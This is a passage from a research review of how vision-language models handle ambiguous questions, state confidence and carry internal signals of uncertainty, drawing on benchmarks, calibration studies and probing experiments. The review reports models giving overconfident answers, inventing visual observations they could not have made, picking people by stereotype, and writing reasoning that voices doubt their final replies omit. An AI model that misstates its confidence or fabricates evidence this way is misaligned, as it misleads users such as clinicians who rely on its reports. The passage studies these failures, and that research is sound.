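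Hints could also affect which animal the model named. On the new duck-rabbit pictures, hints about the first letter raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's probability of naming the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43. On control pictures that showed only the other animal, the probability stayed at 0.03 to 0.05 with the same hints. A user who says they expect a rabbit may therefore get the answer "rabbit" for an ambiguous picture, with no sign that the hint affected the answer.

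Takatsuki and colleagues' internal analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B supports Agate's claim that both readings reach the language model. When they decoded the visual tokens inside the language model, some parts of the picture gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Removing the tokens for one animal almost eliminated it from the answer. But as the picture rotated, the animal the model named generally followed the balance between the two sets of tokens. The visual evidence therefore helps determine which animal the model names, even if the language model is what leaves the other out of the reply.

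The model's object count seems to be part of the reason. Takatsuki and colleagues replaced single visual tokens from an ambiguous picture with tokens from the duck-beside-rabbit control. A few of these swaps made the model more likely to answer "2" instead of "1" and to continue with "and" instead of ending the sentence. The Raven-Bear results fit this, because the three models that named both animals in 43 to 51 per cent of cases were the least inclined to count one object. A count of one is right for the duck-rabbit, but it should lead the model to write "a duck or a rabbit" rather than just "a duck".

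### When a question fits several things

A clear photograph can cause a similar problem if the user asks "What color is the bus?" and it shows three buses. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2025), in *RACQUET*, wrote 500 such questions about everyday photographs, avoiding pictures in which one candidate stood out. They sorted the replies into three types:

- An explicit reply asks which bus the user means or gives the colour of more than one.
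- An implicit reply describes one bus but identifies it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue".
- A high-risk reply says only "The bus is red".

The implicit type does not acknowledge the ambiguity, but a user who meant another bus can at least notice the misunderstanding.

Four people answered 25 of the questions, and 91 per cent of their replies were explicit, with about as many clarifying questions as lists. GPT-4o, the best model, gave explicit replies 43.3 per cent of the time. More than 79 per cent of the replies from the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat were high-risk. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, had the lowest high-risk rate, at 17.1 per cent.

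All of the models' explicit replies were lists, and none asked the user to clarify the question. Adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" increased explicit replies from GPT-4o and LLaVA but reduced Molmo's. It produced very few clarifying questions. *RACQUET* has no unambiguous questions for comparison, so a model that listed everything in every photograph would get a perfect score.

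When models reasoned step by step, it was easier to see that they could notice an ambiguity without reporting it. GPT-4o mentioned several candidates at some point in 69 per cent of these replies, but no model's final answer explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity more than 16.1 per cent of the time. The prompt may have contributed, because asking for reasoning "before providing the final answer" suggests that there should be only one.

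When models described a single candidate, they chose the largest or most central one 76 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for a random choice. They could also choose by stereotype. Testoni and colleagues generated 45 pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability. GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one case when asked "What is the person wearing?" When the question was about "the assertive person" or "the emotional person", they described both much less often and usually picked whoever fitted the stereotype, even though nothing in the pictures showed which person the adjective described.

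### How often models ask back

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests clarifying questions more directly with a benchmark called ClearVQA. The researchers made clear questions ambiguous by removing the words that identified an object, leaving out what the user wanted to know, or misspelling an important word. They mixed these with clear questions and recorded whether each model asked for clarification.

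GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4V, an older model, on 33.2 per cent. GPT-4o's rate was much higher here than in *RACQUET*, which suggests that how often it asks depends heavily on the questions and the test set-up.

GPT-4o asked for clarification more often than GPT-4V, but 29 per cent of its requests were about questions that were already clear, compared with 12 per cent of GPT-4V's. If the test contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 19 per cent of the clear ones and GPT-4V on about 5 per cent.

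Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on examples of when to ask a clarifying question, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The trained model asked for clarification on 54.1 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and only 6 per cent of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. Allowing it to ask raised its answer score on ambiguous questions from 31.6 to 37.9 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the clarifying exchange with a caption of the image, the score was 33.3, so the extra text alone does not account for the gain.

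GPT-4 played the user in this test. It had the intended question and replied "yes" or "no". Real users might be less consistent, but they could also give more useful answers than "no".

### Training models to choose a strategy

AQuA, a dataset by Jang and Kim, tests whether a model can choose between answering a question, listing the possible answers and asking for clarification. Its 3,600 test questions are divided equally among four levels. Level 0 questions are clear, while the rest use vague words such as "this". At Level 1, the word has one obvious meaning, and the model must answer and say what the word refers to. At Level 2, the word could refer to two or three things, and the model should list the possible answers. At Level 3, it could refer to five or more, and the model should ask which one is meant.

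A program selected the photographs for Levels 1 to 3 by counting the large objects near the centre. GPT-5 then wrote the questions and answers. The table shows how often models used the intended strategy, whether or not their facts were right. In the "told the strategies" condition, the prompt described the four strategies.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
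| GPT-5, told the strategies | 95% | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the strategies | 99% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told the strategies | 100% | 6% | 17% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97% | 0% | 33% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on examples | 100% | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, examples and reinforcement learning | 100% | 77% | 82% | 86% |

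The low scores at Level 1 are not a serious failure. If a user shows the model a photograph of a hot dog and asks "What toppings are on this?", "Mustard and ketchup" is a fine answer, but it is scored as Level 0 in AQuA and therefore wrong. In their human check, Jang and Kim combined Levels 0 and 1 into a single option, answering directly, so the results don't support scoring the two levels separately.

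At Levels 2 and 3, all the untrained models mostly gave one answer when several candidates fitted, which is a real problem. The small Qwen model's 33 per cent at Level 2 looks better than it is, because the model tends to write "I am not sure" and list options whenever it can't settle on one answer, whatever the level of ambiguity.

Describing the strategies helped Gemini and the large Qwen model ask for clarification, but hardly affected GPT-5 at Level 3. Jang and Kim also had GPT-5 judge and revise its own replies ten times. This brought it to 43 per cent at Level 2 and 19 per cent at Level 3, but took much more computation.

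Training had a much larger effect. The small Qwen model first learned from AQuA's example replies. Reinforcement learning on 60 more examples then rewarded it for choosing the right strategy, with a smaller reward if the reply contained a factual error. This second stage made the model better at listing and asking but worse at Level 1.

People agreed with the benchmark 64 per cent of the time at each of Levels 2 and 3. The final model scores well above that at both levels, so it has partly learned AQuA's particular boundary between listing answers and asking for clarification.

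The near-perfect score on clear questions also needs cautious interpretation, because AQuA's clear questions avoid words such as "this" and "these", while its ambiguous ones rely on such vague wording. A model could learn from the text alone which questions to answer plainly, though it would still need the photograph to distinguish Levels 1, 2 and 3. The trained model did almost as well on photographs from another collection, but Jang and Kim generated those questions in the same way.

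A model that chooses the right strategy can still get the facts wrong. Jang and Kim's small final model was better than GPT-5 at recognising that a question had several answers, but much worse at describing what was in the photograph. Their judge found factual errors in 19 per cent of its replies, about the same as before training, compared with under 2 per cent for GPT-5.

### When asking back is the wrong reply

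A clarifying question makes the user send another message, which is unnecessary if the model could have inferred the answer or listed the possibilities. For two apples on a counter, answering "One is red and the other is greenish-yellow" is quicker than asking "Which apple do you mean?" With 15 skiers on a slope, a list of jacket colours would be long and hard to match to the people, so a question is more useful.

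The benchmarks score these choices differently. RACQUET counts the reply about the apples as acknowledging the ambiguity, and AQuA counts it as correct because there are only two candidates. ClearVQA's measure of how well models recognise ambiguity gives credit only for a clarifying question, so it would count the same reply as a failure. It would also penalise a model that sensibly ignored an obvious spelling mistake. Recall on ClearVQA therefore measures how often a model asks for clarification, not how often it handles ambiguity well.

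A clarifying question is also useful only if the user can answer it. For a duck-rabbit, "Do you mean the duck or the rabbit?" makes little sense if the user only wants to know what the picture shows. As Testoni and colleagues point out, people with visual impairments may ask ambiguous questions because they can't see that there are several candidates. If a blind person at a bus stop asks "Where's the bus headed?", the reply "Which bus?" is not much help. A more helpful reply is "There are two buses. The nearer one is going to the station and the other to the airport", which answers the question and explains why it was ambiguous.

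## How reliable is the confidence a model states?

When researchers ask vision-language models how sure they are of an answer, most give a high figure that falls little, if at all, when their accuracy drops. A few do much better. Developers can correct the figures using past results, but the usual corrections don't make a model better at picking out its own mistakes.

The direct questions in this section are about how sure the model is of its own answer. In most of these studies, the model answers a question about an image and states its confidence in the same reply.

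### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

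Suppose a model reads 100 shop signs and only ever states one of two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.14, so its stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 14 percentage points on average.

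A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model above got 64 signs right. If it had said "64 per cent" every time, its ECE would have been 0, but the user could not have told which readings to check. AUROC reveals this problem. Here it is the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.50 for a model that always says 64 per cent and 0.58 for the one in the table.

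ECE is never smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. If a paper reports ECE and accuracy but not average confidence, readers can therefore infer that the average confidence is within the accuracy plus or minus the ECE.

### Stated confidence across tasks

The broadest comparison is *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025). They asked models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The tasks covered academic questions about images (MMMU-Pro), videos, visual facts (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics (including MathVista). They divided the models into three groups: ordinary instruction-tuned models, models that reason mainly in text, and models that also use images in their reasoning. The last group contained only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

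| Model | Reasoning | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | Visual SimpleQA: accuracy | Visual SimpleQA: ECE | MathVista: accuracy | MathVista: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 74% | 0.05 | 74% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | With images | 69% | 0.17 | 67% | 0.07 | 49% | 0.39 |
| o1 | In text | 70% | 0.25 | 71% | 0.15 | 47% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | In text | 55% | 0.31 | 46% | 0.37 | 45% | 0.44 |
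| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65% | 0.32 | 67% | 0.28 | 48% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 54% | 0.39 | 50% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 39% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.25 | 46% | 0.42 |

Most of these models were overconfident. The video results suggest that GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted its confidence to task difficulty. Its accuracy was 75, 62 and 41 per cent on the three parts of the video benchmark. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was 97, 97 and 96 per cent. o3 had similar accuracy (75, 71 and 42 per cent), but its ECE implies that its average confidence fell from at least 67 per cent on the first part to at most 51 per cent on the last.

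Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. That may be true, but the evidence comes from two closed models from one company, so other differences in their training could explain the result. On MMMU-Pro and MathVista, o4-mini was also closer in calibration to o1, which reasons in text, than to o3. MathVista is a useful check because all ten models in the main comparison scored between 43 and 50 per cent on it, so accuracy explains little of the difference in calibration. o3 was clearly the best calibrated there, while o4-mini was only slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

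Images seem to make calibration harder. When Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems as pictures and as text, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.43 with pictures and 0.20 with text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.22 and 0.13. The models were often less accurate with pictures but did not lower their stated confidence enough to match. o3 was again an exception, with 0.04 for pictures and 0.08 for text.

They also tried a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image in detail and states its confidence in that description. It then answers the question and gives a second confidence figure that takes the first into account. This lowered ECE from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B model, but both remained badly overconfident. About half of the larger model's improvement could have come from a 3.3-point rise in accuracy, since an overconfident model's ECE falls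 when it gets more answers right.

### Open and yes-or-no questions in medicine

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, compared 1,342 open-ended questions about medical images with 670 yes-or-no questions. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.419 on the open-ended questions and 0.243 on the yes-or-no questions.

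Calibration was therefore worse on open questions, probably because the models got fewer of them right. With a prompt that did not ask for confidence, the same models were right on about 47 per cent of the open questions and 72 per cent of the others. A model that stated the same confidence for both kinds would have an ECE gap of about 25 points, and the actual gap was 18. A guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMET* that a question such as "What letter of the alphabet is on the bottle?" has 26 possible answers, so poor visibility leaves more room for error.

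Stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on open questions, even though its ECE was worse there. Its average AUROC for these three models was 0.64 on open questions and 0.56 on yes-or-no questions. Neither is good, but a clinician deciding which answers to double-check would learn a little more from the confidence stated on open questions.

Rewording the request did not reliably improve calibration. When Byun and colleagues asked for three guesses with a probability for each, InternVL3-8B's expected calibration error on open questions fell from 0.353 to 0.140, but Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.363 to 0.420. Warning the models that they would be punished for confident mistakes had little effect on either model's error.

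They also asked about certainty in a separate query after the model had answered: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" On yes-or-no questions, InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.69, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell slightly. On open questions, InternVL3-8B's ECE was 0.906, which would mean that almost all of its answers were wrong. The same model got more than half right under another prompt, so something probably went wrong with the answers or their scoring in this condition. The high ECE is therefore not good evidence that asking separately makes models more overconfident.

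Correcting the stated confidence afterwards worked much better. One method, Platt scaling, uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 95 per cent, the method replaces 95 with about 60. Platt scaling reduced average ECE to 0.042 on open questions and 0.038 on yes-or-no questions. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC did not change. A hospital could use the corrected figures to work out roughly how many of a model's answers are wrong, but they would be no better than the original figures for finding which ones.

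### Damaged images

If stated confidence reflected the visual evidence, it should fall as an image gets harder to read. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested this in *Know What You do Not Know* by adding noise, blur or JPEG compression to photographs at five levels of severity. They asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, to answer a question and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent.

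Accuracy fell as the image damage got worse, while confidence fell more slowly or stayed about the same, so expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose. The effect was clearest on 29 deliberately difficult questions. It was small for blur and compression on 36 easier ones, which the models could often still answer. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95 per cent confidence. After moderate noise hid the tag, the model said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, also with 95 per cent confidence.

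The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged images. Borszukovszki and colleagues left these refusals out of accuracy and ECE, because a refusal is neither right nor wrong. A model that refuses the hardest questions can therefore have a lower ECE even if its confidence on the rest is no better calibrated than another model's. GPT-4 Vision generally had the lowest ECE and refused difficult questions much more often than the others, so part of its lead may have come from these refusals.

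In a counting test, the models expressed doubt by giving a range instead of a percentage. They had to be 95 per cent sure that the range contained the true number, but in most conditions fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges were too narrow. The test used only 13 pictures, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they were far below 95 per cent even when the pictures were undamaged.

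Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its answer. The study used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible dish names, and simulated common problems with phone pictures. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 per cent in all 19 conditions. Its token probabilities usually separated right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence did.

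| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approximate) | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong compression | 95% | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

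The evidence for this is weaker than the AUROC figures suggest. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, including the original photographs, but in at least three of them the model made only about one mistake. An AUROC based on one mistake shows only how that mistake ranked against the correct answers. The blur, low-light and glare results are more convincing. However, the conditions used the same 100 photographs, so the same few difficult dishes may account for many of the errors.

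In severe low light, the only condition with many mistakes, token probability did no better than stated confidence. Accuracy fell 77 points from its level on the original photographs, while stated confidence fell about 3 points and token probability 6. The failure was therefore in the model's token probabilities as well as in the confidence it stated. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking image quality before sending an image to the model.

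Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may also have contributed to the nearly constant figure of 90 per cent. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated any confidence. In a small pilot with three prompts, it gave a readable figure only once and otherwise replied with just the name of a dish.

Ferdous's results also show that correcting a model's confidence afterwards can make it less reliable on images unlike those used to fit the correction. Qwen2-VL-2B was slightly underconfident on the original photographs, where it was right 99 per cent of the time but stated a confidence of about 90 per cent. A correction fitted to such photographs raised its confidence and cut ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction also raised its confidence, but ECE worsened from 0.650 to 0.756. A hospital that corrected a model's confidence using clear scans could likewise make it more overconfident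 on blurred ones.

### Should stated confidence count as testimony?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that a statement such as "I'm 95% sure" should be judged like a witness's testimony, by the reasons the model gives and how it responds to contrary evidence, rather than by calibration. On this view, calibration suits measurements such as token probabilities.

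The paper proposes three standards. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, which are facts that undermine a claim. If a model identifies a shop as a bakery and the user points out that a car covers most of the sign, the model's confidence should fall. If the user only asks "Are you sure?", the evidence has not changed, so there is no reason for it to fall. The second is that confidence should match the reasons given, so a model that reports only the letters BA as visible should not give "Bakery" 95 per cent confidence. The third is coherence between image and language.

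The paper illustrates its argument with a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The test included noise and covered areas in the images, as well as challenges in text and pressure without new evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons but kept its confidence near the maximum when the images were mildly damaged, even as the evidence it cited got weaker. A test of one model on 30 items is too small to estimate how common this problem is. At that sample size, a measured rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

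The standards capture something that ECE misses, because ECE measures calibration across many answers, while someone with one photograph of a shop needs to know whether to trust one answer. If the model says "I can see BA, but a car covers the rest", they can check that against the photograph, which they can't do with "40 per cent". A test that records only first answers also can't show how a model responds when a user corrects it.

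But calibration is still necessary, because plausible reasons don't guarantee that a model has looked carefully. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested models that write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" while reasoning. After a model had reasoned about an image, the researchers swapped the image for a similar one with a different meaning. The models overwhelmingly missed the change, and accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent. A model could likewise learn to write convincing reasons for its confidence without basing the number it states on them.

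Interpreting the 30-item test also requires checking calibration, because slightly weaker evidence doesn't always make an answer less likely to be right. Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, still recognised nearly all the food in mildly damaged photographs, so high confidence was appropriate there. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have lowered its confidence depends on how much its accuracy fell.

A better test would combine the two approaches by changing the evidence and checking whether confidence and accuracy move together. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models, using eight methods of estimating uncertainty. When the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, accuracy collapsed but the uncertainty estimates barely changed.

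## Do models register uncertainty that they do not state?

A simple classifier can often tell from a vision-language model's hidden states that an image doesn't contain the answer to a question, even when the model answers it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain, because a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Most of the direct questions in this section are about what an image or video shows. He and Chen also use answerability questions, and one study of repeated sampling uses open descriptions. None of the results comes from asking a model how sure it is.

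### How a probe reads hidden states

He and Chen used their benchmark VAD-R to look for signs of doubt in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They gave the unmodified model a photograph and a plain question, then recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. They did this for 1,226 training questions.

At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for the answerable questions and did the same for the unanswerable ones. The line from the second average to the first is the answerability direction. If $h$ is the hidden state for a new question, $c$ the midpoint between the two averages, $\hat{d}$ the direction scaled to length 1 and $\sigma$ the spread of the training scores, then the question's score is

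$$z = \frac{(h - c)\cdot\hat{d}}{\sigma}$$

A positive score puts the question on the answerable side. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for unanswerable questions and (5, 5) for answerable ones. The midpoint is (3, 3.5) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A new question with hidden state (2, 3) scores −1.1 before division by the spread, so the probe classifies it as unanswerable.

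He and Chen then computed a second direction in the same way from answerability questions. They tested both directions on 326 questions that they had not used to compute either one. At layer 31, the second direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 91.95 per cent on hidden states from answerability questions and 90.01 per cent on those from plain questions. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures at layer 22 were 94.51 and 93.98 per cent. So the hidden states contain the information that distinguishes the two groups when the model gets a plain question, in much the same form as when someone asks about the evidence.

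The probe can't have relied on the question or the photograph alone, because neither reveals the answer in VAD-R. But the direction may capture only the kinds of missing evidence common in that benchmark, mostly objects that are too small or partly hidden. He and Chen also tested an existing method that fits a classifier to the 3B model's scores for the first word of its reply. Its AUROC was 0.91 on VAD-R but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA. The VAD-R result shows that information about whether evidence is missing reaches the first-word scores. The low AUROCs on the other two benchmarks give reason to doubt that the classifier found a general sign of missing evidence.

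### Testing a probe on different videos

Pramono and colleagues tested how far such a signal generalizes in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their probe used logistic regression, which weights each number in the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the question is unanswerable. Within a single TRAPSBench dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 1 from the first layer. That score is weak evidence of such a signal, because a probe could reach it by detecting whether a video contains a wall rather than whether evidence is missing.

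They therefore trained each probe on one of the four datasets and tested it on another. The twelve combinations gave AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91, averaging 0.79. The 0.91 came from a probe trained on videos with a wall and tested on faulty questions about intact videos, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" That score measures how well the probe detects nonsensical questions. On test sets where visual evidence was missing, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

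The most convincing results come from probes trained on faulty questions and tested on missing evidence. The answerable and unanswerable cases differed only in the question during training, but differed in the video during testing. A probe trained this way could not have learned what a wall or a shortened video looks like, yet the four AUROCs were 0.65, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86.

All of these figures are somewhat too high, because Pramono and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination and reported that layer's result. Some layers will do better than chance by luck, which probably explains the 0.57. Choosing the layer on a third dataset would have avoided the problem.

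They also repeated the analysis on only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered, each paired with its answerable version, to check whether the probe was just detecting when the model would abstain. The average AUROC for each type of transfer fell by no more than 0.03. In Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the corresponding averages were between 0.72 and 0.91. The probe can therefore still distinguish unanswerable cases from answerable ones when the model answers without expressing doubt.

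### What steering changed

A probe only reads hidden states. Steering changes them, to see whether the reply changes too. Pramono and colleagues took the average hidden state at layer 20 for unanswerable cases, subtracted the average for answerable ones and scaled the difference to length 1. They then added a multiple of this vector $v$ to the hidden state of every token as the model read the prompt and wrote its reply:

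$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

They tried strengths ($\alpha$) up to 10, with 50 pairs of videos for each combination of datasets. They added the vector on answerable questions to make the model abstain, and subtracted it on unanswerable ones to make it answer. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rates, averaged over eight combinations, for vectors computed without giving the model permission to abstain.

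| Prompt during steering | Answerable questions: before | Answerable questions: vector added | Unanswerable questions: before | Unanswerable questions: vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Permission to abstain | 11% | 54% | 67% | 32% |

When the model was allowed to abstain, the vector clearly influenced its choice. But every abstention the vector induced was a mistake, because those questions had answers. Pramono and colleagues did not add the vector for unanswerable questions, where abstaining would have been right, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can fix the fault. Adding the same vector to every input might also just make the model more likely to abstain on every question, which would raise both recall and false abstention.

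Steering almost never induced abstention under the standard prompt. Pramono and colleagues interpret this to mean that the signal is present but the prompt blocks its expression. They argue that if the model merely preferred to answer, such strong steering would have weakened that preference at least a little.

However, a strong enough preference could produce the same result. In one combination with permission to abstain, steering raised abstention on answerable questions from 18 to 90 per cent, which multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 41. If the chance of abstaining under the standard prompt were one in a thousand, the same increase in odds would raise it to about 4 per cent. Pramono and colleagues observed at most 5 per cent in any combination. The effect varied by model. Under the standard prompt, the same kind of steering raised abstention on answerable questions from 3 to 17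 per cent in Gemma and from 13 to 50 per cent in LLaVA, although LLaVA responded much less in a later rerun.

### Is the fault only in expression?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expressing uncertainty, not perceiving it. The strongest behavioural evidence is that recall rises greatly in the larger models when they are permitted to abstain. The evidence from inside the models is weaker, partly because the signals that a probe reads best are not always the ones that affect the reply. The next table compares how well a probe reads each signal with how much the signal affects the reply in Qwen3-VL-8B. The steering columns show how often the model abstained on answerable questions at the strongest setting when it was permitted to abstain.

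| Probe or vector learned from | Videos that stop early: probe AUROC | Videos that stop early: abstention after steering | Videos with a wall: probe AUROC | Videos with a wall: abstention after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with a wall | 0.76 | 90% | – | 46% |
| Faulty questions about the wall scenes | 0.65 | 100% | 0.84 | 48% |
| Videos that stop early | – | 70% | 0.88 | 2% |
| Faulty questions about the chaotic scenes | 0.81 | 96% | 0.86 | 4% |

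Without steering, the model abstained on 18 per cent of the answerable questions in the early-stopping set and none in the wall set. The probe trained on videos that stop early performed best on the wall set, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the vector learned from the same videos had almost no effect there. The vector with the strongest effect corresponds to the weakest probe in the table, which had an AUROC of 0.65. The probes and vectors came from different layers and calculations, so their results needn't match, but a high AUROC evidently doesn't mean that a probe has found the signal that controls abstention.

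The results also make it unlikely that the model has one general signal for missing evidence. At layer 20, the vectors for the two kinds of missing evidence had a cosine of −0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the lack of information obvious, while a video that stops early looks normal. The exact steering rates are uncertain because these runs used the original benchmark, in which some wall pairs shared an answerable video.

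An experiment by He and Chen also suggests that changing a signal in a model's hidden states may not change its behaviour. They trained the 3B model to choose between answering and abstaining, and added a second goal that pulled its answerability scores under plain questions towards those under answerability questions. This raised the share of right choices only from 76.67 to 77.33 per cent. The scores already separated answerable from unanswerable questions well under both requests, so there may have been little left to gain. But switching from a plain question to an answerability question moved the average hidden state about nine times as far in other directions as along the answerability direction. Asking about answerability may therefore change the task the model performs much more than the amount of doubt in its hidden states.

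Perception probably fails in some cases. Pramono and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier, which assigns each case to the group with the nearest average hidden state. It caught 89 per cent of the unanswerable cases in which a wall hid the outcome, but 34 per cent of those at the exit of a tunnel and only 7 or 8 per cent of those with tumbling dice or a seesaw. Its fixed cut-off may suit some scenes badly, so a better classifier might catch more. Still, the signal seems weaker when it is less obvious that evidence is missing.

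The wording of the failures also makes them hard to describe as unexpressed doubt. Nearly all of them included invented observations, and 74 to 89 per cent included conclusions that didn't follow from what the model claimed to see. In one video where the object's motion was completely hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object entered from the right at 1.0 seconds, hit the wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back. If the model had only left out its doubt, it would have given an unsupported answer without also inventing evidence for it.

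The invented observations and the probe results are compatible if the model's internal signal of uncertainty disappears as it writes. He and Chen read the hidden state before the reply begins, and the standard TRAPSBench prompt asks for a brief analysis before the final answer. The hidden state could at first signal that evidence is missing. The model could then write a plausible description of events because the prompt calls for one, and give the answer that fits that description. Researchers could test this by applying the probe again after the invented sentence. If the signal had disappeared, writing the description would be part of the problem.

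### Doubt in the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before the final reply, and this reasoning can contain doubt that the reply leaves out. Pramono and colleagues looked for such doubt in about 100 failures from each of three reasoning models and found it in 17 to 24 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the failures. Two of the researchers relabelled 100 failures from a slightly different set of models without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on whether doubt was present 89 per cent of the time.

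In roughly a fifth of these failures, a user who read the reasoning would have seen doubt that the final reply left out. In the other four fifths, the reasoning expressed no doubt either, so most failures can't be explained by a model writing out its doubt and then omitting it from the reply.

Reasoning helped some models and hurt others. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often, possibly by serving as a check on what the video showed. In one example, a video of a seesaw stopped early. The reply without reasoning described the ball rolling into the blue bin, while the reply with reasoning was that no ball was visible and its path could not be determined.

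The reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model had the highest rate of doubt, 24 per cent, but abstained less often than the ordinary version. Given one seesaw video, it described a block slightly left of centre and inferred from this that the ball would roll left. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini abstains when in doubt, while Qwen answers anyway.

The doubt rates can't establish this difference, because the sample contains only failures. It excludes cases in which Gemini doubted and then abstained, so Gemini's 20 per cent reflects only doubt that it did not act on. A fair comparison would need the rate of doubt across all unanswerable questions, including those on which the model abstained.

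Reasoning also harmed Qwen more on some kinds of question than on others. In the original evaluation, it lowered Qwen's recall by 11 to 14 points on faulty questions but by only 1 or 2 points on missing visual evidence. In the later evaluation, reasoning made a larger difference when evidence was missing. For videos that stop early, Qwen's PECS, which combines accuracy with J, was 0.010 with reasoning and 0.069 without.

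Pramono and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of how they were trained. If training rewards fluent reasoning that reaches a firm conclusion and does not penalise speculation, a model may learn to give a firm answer despite uncertainty. They did not test this by training models with different rewards. Their explanation would fit the finding that Qwen's reasoning version abstained more often than the ordinary version when the prompt allowed it, since this suggests that reasoning had not destroyed its ability to detect a problem.

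### What repeated sampling shows

Researchers can also look for unstated doubt without access to hidden states, by making the same request several times with some randomness in the choice of words. One common measure, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread. If a share $p_k$ of the replies falls in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

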